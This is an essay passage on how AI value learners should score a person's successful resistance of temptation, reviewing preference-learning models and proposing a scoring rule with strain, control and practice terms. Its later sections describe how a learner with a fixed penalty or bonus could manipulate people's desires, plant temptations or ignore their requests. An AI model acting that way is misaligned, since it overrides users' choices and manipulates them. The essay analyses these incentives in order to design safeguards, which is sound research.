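Severe struggles can also leave people less able to develop in other ways. Hirji describes two equally talented imaginary Elizabethan poets, William and his sister Judith. William has an education and time to write, while Judith has chores, an unwanted marriage and people who discourage her, and she produces only middling sonnets. She may use her will more than William does, but it is a tragedy that she never becomes the poet she could have been. Similarly, an alcoholic who needs most of his energy to stay sober may have little left for his music or his children. On Bradford's view, only intense struggles count,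 and these are also the most likely to leave no energy for anything else.

### Practice for later temptations

A person can have a good reason to face temptation even if resisting has no value in itself. She may get better at resisting, or learn that she can rely on herself, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest. In that case, resisting is useful the way practising scales is useful to a pianist, and she would lose nothing if she could get the same results more easily.

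Kiper, Newman and Oyserman (2025), in *Difficulty-as-improvement in daily life*, report that believing difficulties build character supports well-being and effort, and helps people experience successes. These benefits come from holding the belief, so people could have them even if their difficulties did not build their character. The finding also gives no reason to think that the struggle itself is good for them.

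We can separate the two kinds of value by imagining a temptation that comes too late to be practice for anything. Suppose the alcoholic is in the last week of his life and has promised his daughter that he will die sober. A visitor who doesn't know this offers him a whisky. He wants it badly but turns it down. Refusing seems better for him than giving in would have been, and he may be right to be proud. But he would also have kept his promise if no one had offered him a drink, and most people who cared about him would have preferred that.

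## How should a value learner score successful resistance?

A value learner has to infer what a person values from the times they resisted temptation, and also decide what to do about the temptations they have yet to meet. An AI system that arranged the dying alcoholic's visits could have made sure that nobody offered him a whisky, but it would first have had to find out whether he wanted that. A system could also correctly conclude that the woman at lunch prefers salad to burgers and still not know whether to book her a table somewhere that serves both.

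### What existing methods assume

Programs that learn values from behaviour usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. On that assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit seems to value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that also allows for present bias and false beliefs. It compares many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, degree of present bias and how randomly they choose, and works out which of them would be most likely to behave as the observed person did.

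Their main example is about walking to lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route around the shop. The program can infer that both prefer the cafe. When someone chose donuts on two trips out of three, the program still put the probability that he preferred the cafe at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought he did.

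The model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is how many steps away the reward is and k is the strength of the person's present bias. Suppose the woman passes a burger bar two steps before she reaches a salad bar. At the burger bar's door, the burger is worth 4 to her and the salad is worth 10 ÷ (1 + 2k). If k is 1, the salad is worth only 3.3 and she goes in for the burger. If k is 0.5, the salad is worth 5 and she walks on. The model has no term for strain, so she then gets the salad's full value of 10, and her resistance shows only that her present bias was weak enough for her to walk on.

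The omission can also lead the program to draw wrong conclusions about people. Suppose she is sure she could walk past the burger bar but takes a longer route to spare herself the struggle. The program can't attribute the detour to strain, so it has to attribute it to a false belief, a random choice or a present bias so strong that she would have given in.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper models each user as an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. The far-sighted self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self isn't interested, but the paper treats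 the far-sighted self's preferences as the user's real ones.

Suppose a user's far-sighted self wants to watch four videos on average. Each video she wants is worth 2 points to her, and the time any video takes is worth 1 point elsewhere. Without an impulsive self, she gains 4 points. If there is a 50 per cent chance after each video that her impulsive self wants another, she watches one more than she wanted on average and gains 3. At 75 per cent she watches three more and gains 1, and at 80 per cent she watches four more and gains nothing. Above 80 per cent, she stops visiting. The platform's operators see her sessions grow from four videos to eight before she suddenly leaves, and may think they were serving her better and better.

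In this model, a user can resist temptation only by staying away from the platform. Once she is on it, she never resists a video that appeals to her impulsive self. Her score for staying away is the same whether she longs to go back or never thinks about it.

In another model, people can resist in the moment. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item a value for enrichment and another for temptation, which correspond roughly to u and v. Users pick the item with the highest weighted average of the two. If the woman weights them equally, the salad averages 5 and the burger 3.5, so she takes the salad. The recommender tries to maximise the enrichment of what people consume, so her lunch scores 10 whether or not she was shown the burger, and showing it counts as harm only if she picks it.

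Anwar and colleagues notice the gap, writing that tempting but unenriching content creates desires that are "costly to fulfill yet unsatisfying to leave unmet". But their objective leaves out that dissatisfaction, and their evidence wouldn't reveal it. They separate enrichment from temptation by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that people think more about enrichment when they rate than when they choose. If the woman gives her salad five stars, the system learns that the salad was good, but not what it was like to order it with a burger on the next line.

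Some newer methods also use the time people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents it as an easy-to-collect extra signal for systems trained on human choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a system can't adapt to every new kind of person from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. In its model, people decide faster when the options differ more in value. A choice between options 1 point apart takes nearly three times as long as one between options 6 points apart. If the woman hesitates because she is fighting a strong craving, such a system would score the salad as only barely better for her than the burger.

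### Why watching her for longer won't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values, so a learner can't work out how bad strain is for her just by collecting more of it. They describe a person by what she values and by her *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. A learner sees only the actions, and any set of values could have led to them, because one can always imagine a planner that produces the same actions whatever the person values.

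Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such a planner, absurd as it sounds. One of the simplest explanations of the woman's behaviour is that she values nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does at each moment. A third is that she wants the opposite and always does what is worst by her own standards. An explanation that most people would find reasonable has to describe many particular biases, so it is probably more complicated than any of these. For every reasonable explanation, there is also one about equally simple in which all her values are reversed.

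The result holds even if the learner already knows what the woman would do in every possible situation. So it also covers choices between menus, which are the best behavioural evidence about strain. Suppose she pays to have the burger taken off the menu, though she would have resisted it anyway. She may dislike the strain and plan sensibly to avoid it. Or she may be glad whenever she has resisted, but overestimate each morning how unpleasant resisting will be. Or she may not care about the strain and just like feeling organised. In all three cases, she would make the same payments and eat the same meals.

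People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as a reasonable choice, which nobody could learn from behaviour alone. Giving a learner the assumption that people don't always do what is worst for them would rule out the most absurd explanations of the woman's payment, but not the three in the last paragraph, each of which describes a fairly ordinary person. To choose between those, the learner needs an assumption specifically about strain. Gul and Pesendorfer, for example, assume that her morning choice shows what makes her better off.

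Knowing how someone reached a decision may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and think he has a weak hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has a strong one. Anyone who could follow her reasoning would know which. Reports of what the woman felt at lunch could likewise show whether her strain was a welfare loss or an exercise of agency she valued, if the learner interprets them correctly.

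Armstrong later set out a research agenda for supplying the missing assumptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the inferring, while people would provide the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results. People's preferences about their own preferences would affect how the AI combined the rest. The learner could therefore take into account the woman's wish that she didn't crave burgers. But she may also wish to be someone who can overcome a craving, and the learner would still have to decide how much weight to give each wish. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a system cannot infer such higher-order preferences from behaviour at all, and can hardly avoid asking people about them.

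### A scoring rule with separate terms

None of these methods keeps strain apart from the other things that resisting might involve. The following rule does. It is the author's own proposal and not a published method:

score of an episode = outcome − (a × strain) + (b × control) + (c × practice)

- *Outcome* is the commitment utility of what the person chose. It already allows for any pleasure she missed, so the learner shouldn't subtract that again.
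- *Strain* is how bad the struggle felt at the time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The weight a converts it into points.
- *Control* is 1 if she resisted a temptation that was worth resisting, and 0 otherwise. The weight b is how much she values having done so, and it is 0 unless she endorses the struggle on reflection.
- *Practice* is how many points she can expect to gain at later temptations because she resisted this one. The weight c runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how confident the learner is that the gain is real.

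If all three weights are 0, the rule gives the neutral view, on which the woman's lunch scores 10 with or without the burger. If only a is above 0, resisting is always a loss, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. If b or c is large enough, the lunch scores more than 10. Unlike their model, the rule still counts the strain when someone struggles and then gives in.

### Two people who both resist

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both crave the burger, are sure they will resist it, and order the salad. Both rate their strain as 6 out of 10.

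Ruth would give up 3 points to have the burger taken off the menu. A week later she says that she is neither proud of resisting nor any better at it, so b and practice are both 0 for her. The 3 points are therefore her loss from 6 units of strain, which makes a equal to 0.5. Her lunch scores 10 − 3 = 7.

Daniel declines to have the burger removed, even though he could have it removed for free. Suppose he dislikes strain as much as Ruth does, so he also loses 3 points. A week later he says he is glad he resisted, and further questions suggest this is worth 2 points to him. His record also suggests each success raises his chance of resisting at each of the next four lunches by 10 percentage points, and each later success is worth 5 points more to him than a lapse. The practice is therefore worth 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2 points. If the learner trusts that estimate fully, his lunch scores 10 − 3 + 2 +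 2 = 11.

Without the later evidence, the learner could not have given Daniel 11 points. He might have declined because he was embarrassed to need help, like the woman who won't remove the candy in Kőszegi and Rabin's example, or because he dislikes having software manage his meals. In either case he may gain nothing from the struggle, and his lunch would score 7, the same as Ruth's.

Daniel may also have wanted to keep his options open. To tell whether people choose differently over time because of temptation or because they are unsure about the future, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes checking whether they prefer to commit in advance or stay flexible. By that test Daniel looks unsure rather than tempted, although he craves the burger as much as Ruth does. A learner could test this more precisely by offering him a menu without the burger and telling him that the kitchen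 will make one if he asks. If he is happy with that, he probably wants flexibility, but if he would rather have the burger on the menu, he may value the struggle itself.

Deciding what to do for Ruth and Daniel is easier than scoring their lunches. Ruth has asked for the burger to be removed, so the learner should remove it. Daniel has said no, so the learner should leave the burger where it is, even though he might be better off without it. Removing it secretly would override his clear refusal because of a guess about his feelings.

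### What evidence would set the weights

The four terms need different kinds of evidence, and each kind can mislead.

| Term | Best evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Choices made well in advance, and ratings afterwards | People may already feel tempted when they choose |
| Strain | Reports during the episode, and payments by people who are sure of resisting | Reports can include disappointment, and payments can include fear of giving in |
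| Control | What people say days or weeks later, and whether they would keep the temptation | Questions about self-control can create the pride they measure |
| Practice | Later behaviour after some temptations are removed at random | People who resist more may differ in other ways |

Payments need care because they measure the combined effect of several terms. If Ruth took 1 point of pride in resisting and would still pay 3 to have the burger removed, the strain must take 4 points off her score. Her lunch would still score 7. A learner would wrongly score it 8 if it counted the strain as equal to her payment and then added her pride. It should use the payment to set the combined effect, and her reports to help divide that between strain and pride. It also needs an estimate of how sure she was of resisting, since part of the payment could be insurance against giving in.

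To measure strain, a value learner should compare a person's mood when she resists temptation with her mood at similar moments when nothing tempts her. It could ask her at a few random times, as Hofmann and colleagues did in Würzburg. Asking at every meal would annoy her and might remind her of food she had forgotten about.

When a woman resists a burger and orders a salad, a value learner should wait until the craving has passed before checking whether she endorses having resisted, and it should start by asking about lunch in general. If she brings up the burger herself and says she is glad she turned it down, that is better evidence than if she agrees that she must be proud. The learner also shouldn't count her satisfaction with the salad as satisfaction with the struggle. It could ask whether she would have been just as pleased if burgers had been off the menu that day.

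There is little direct evidence about practice, and the closest recent experiments concern AI that does people's work for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant for the first 12 problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

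Liu and colleagues noticed that their method of excluding weak participants might have left more of them in the group with the assistant. They corrected this in a second experiment, and the gap shrank. People who had had access to the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent, while the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm seemed to fall on those who had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the difference.

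These experiments show that a system that spares people the effort of doing something can make them worse at it, at least for the next few minutes. *Against frictionless AI* argues more broadly for keeping some effort, partly because struggling with material helps people understand and remember it. That is a strong reason for a tutor to hold back an answer, but a weaker reason to leave a burger on the menu, because doing fractions is a skill and it isn't clear that turning down burgers is one. In Milyavskaya and Inzlicht's study, students who tried harder to resist their desires made no more progress towards their goals. A learner should therefore start with c close to 0 and raise it only for people whose records show that resisting makes later resistance easier.

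*Against frictionless AI* also says that effort makes people feel more competent. That benefit would count under control if the person endorses it. Someone who feels more competent because she turned down a burger may value that feeling even if she is no more likely to turn down the next one.

### What the learner would have a reason to do

Giving every episode of resistance the same fixed penalty or bonus would spare a designer all this laborious measurement, but either would give the learner bad incentives if the learner can influence which temptations people face or what they want. The argument for this, which follows, is also the author's own.

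Suppose the penalty is 3 points. A lunch with a burger on the menu scores 7 and one without scores 10, so a learner that books restaurants scores higher by keeping every dieter away from burgers. That suits Ruth, but Daniel loses something he wanted to keep. The learner could also gain the 3 points in more intrusive ways than choosing the restaurant. It could find excuses to cancel Ruth's lunches with a friend who orders burgers, or show her pictures that put her off meat. It could even talk her out of her diet, since she would then have nothing to resist.

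*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a limit that could have a similar effect. It divides preferences into layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and measures how much the layers disagree about what to do. A system may act only in ways that keep the total disagreement over time below a set level. Ruth adds to the total when her craving favours the burger and her plans favour the salad, even if she never gives in. Because this is a limit, not a penalty, the system has no reason to remove every small conflict. But when the total gets too high, the system can comply by weakening either the craving or the plan. Kanwal and Tran guard against the worst cases with further limits on how much a system may change people's preferences and how much people may later regret the result.

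The incentive to take over exists even without a penalty for strain. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, a system that pursues her values can do better by controlling what she does than by leaving her alone. In their model, the incentive arises with someone who sometimes eats the burger against her own values. A fixed penalty for strain extends the incentive to people like Ruth, who never eat it.

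A fixed bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose a lunch without a burger on the menu scores 10, and resisting a burger loses 3 points for strain but always gains 4.5 for control, for a total of 11.5. The learner now has a reason to ignore Ruth when she asks it to remove the burger, and to add burgers where there were none. If giving in scores 4, adding a burger raises the expected score whenever the chance of resisting is above 80 per cent. At 85 per cent, the expected score is 0.85 × 11.5 + 0.15 × 4, or about 10.4, so the learner would keep putting burgers in front of a dieter who ate about one in seven of them. If the bonus grew with the strength of the temptation, the learner would look for the strongest craving she could probably withstand, or try to create one.

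Personal weights make these problems less severe, because they give the learner no reason to plant temptations for Ruth or to remove Daniel's. But once it has learned that Daniel gains from resisting a burger at lunch, it has a reason to send him a dessert menu as well. It might also encourage whatever makes him crave burgers. Good estimates of what people value are therefore not enough if the learner can also change people's circumstances to suit those estimates.

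### Asking first, and not crediting planted temptations

The most obvious remedy is to ask people what they want before doing anything about their temptations. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users choose at the start between the paper's recommender and one that maximises engagement. They expect users to choose the paper's, because the far-sighted self would be making the decision. But Noor's objection applies, since the prospect of temptation can already influence such a choice. A learner should therefore ask about lunch several days ahead, and about kinds of temptation instead of individual burgers, because asking at noon whether to hide the burgers would defeat the purpose.

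Asking also saves people work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users who try to steer an algorithm towards their real interests, which their behaviour doesn't always reflect. They have to think far enough ahead to consider what the algorithm will learn from each action, or make an extra effort that brings no direct reward. If a food app shows Ruth more burgers every time she looks at one, she has to avoid looking at them, partly to train the app, and a settings page would spare her that strain.

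People's answers are not fully reliable, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and Kanwal and Tran argue that asking about a preference helps to shape it. If Daniel says on Sunday that he likes a challenge and on Wednesday that he is sick of being tempted, the learner should treat him as undecided and make only changes he can easily undo, rather than average the two answers and act on the result.

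Another remedy is to give the learner no credit for temptations it caused. Control and practice would count as 0 for any temptation the learner had planted or strengthened, while the strain would count in full. If the learner added a burger to one of Daniel's lunches, the lunch would score 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 11. It would have scored 10 without the burger, so the learner would have no reason to add it. The rule should make an exception for people who ask for practice, such as a recovering gambler who wants help walking past a betting shop.

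These two remedies deal with different problems. A learner that only asked might plant burgers for Daniel, because he said he liked to resist them. A learner that only withheld credit might still take his burgers away if it wrongly decided that he gained nothing from resisting. It makes sense to use both, and to let the learner count a reduction in strain as a benefit only if the person has agreed to the change that produced it. That condition should cover changes to the person's desires as well as to the menu. Ruth, for example, agreed to have burgers removed from the menu, but not to be put off meat.

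It can be hard to say which temptations a system caused. If the learner books a restaurant that serves burgers, it has put a burger within Ruth's reach, but she might have gone there anyway. Kanwal and Tran would measure a system's influence against a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. They admit this baseline doesn't suit cases like addiction, where leaving things alone may do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann say their framework has no natural default, because failing to help someone can count against a system as much as interfering. For lunches, a reasonable baseline might be where the person ate before she had the system, adjusted for anything she has since asked for. Someone who has just moved to a city has no such record, so the learner would have to ask her.

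Kanwal and Tran also recommend that a system keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. That would protect Daniel, but a system that applied it strictly would refuse Ruth's request to remove an option. A compromise is to let people remove temptations at once and restore them only after a delay. If an alcoholic asks a shopping assistant in January to keep wine out of his orders, it should do so straight away. If he asks for wine again on a Friday evening in March, it could wait until the next morning and check that he still wants it.
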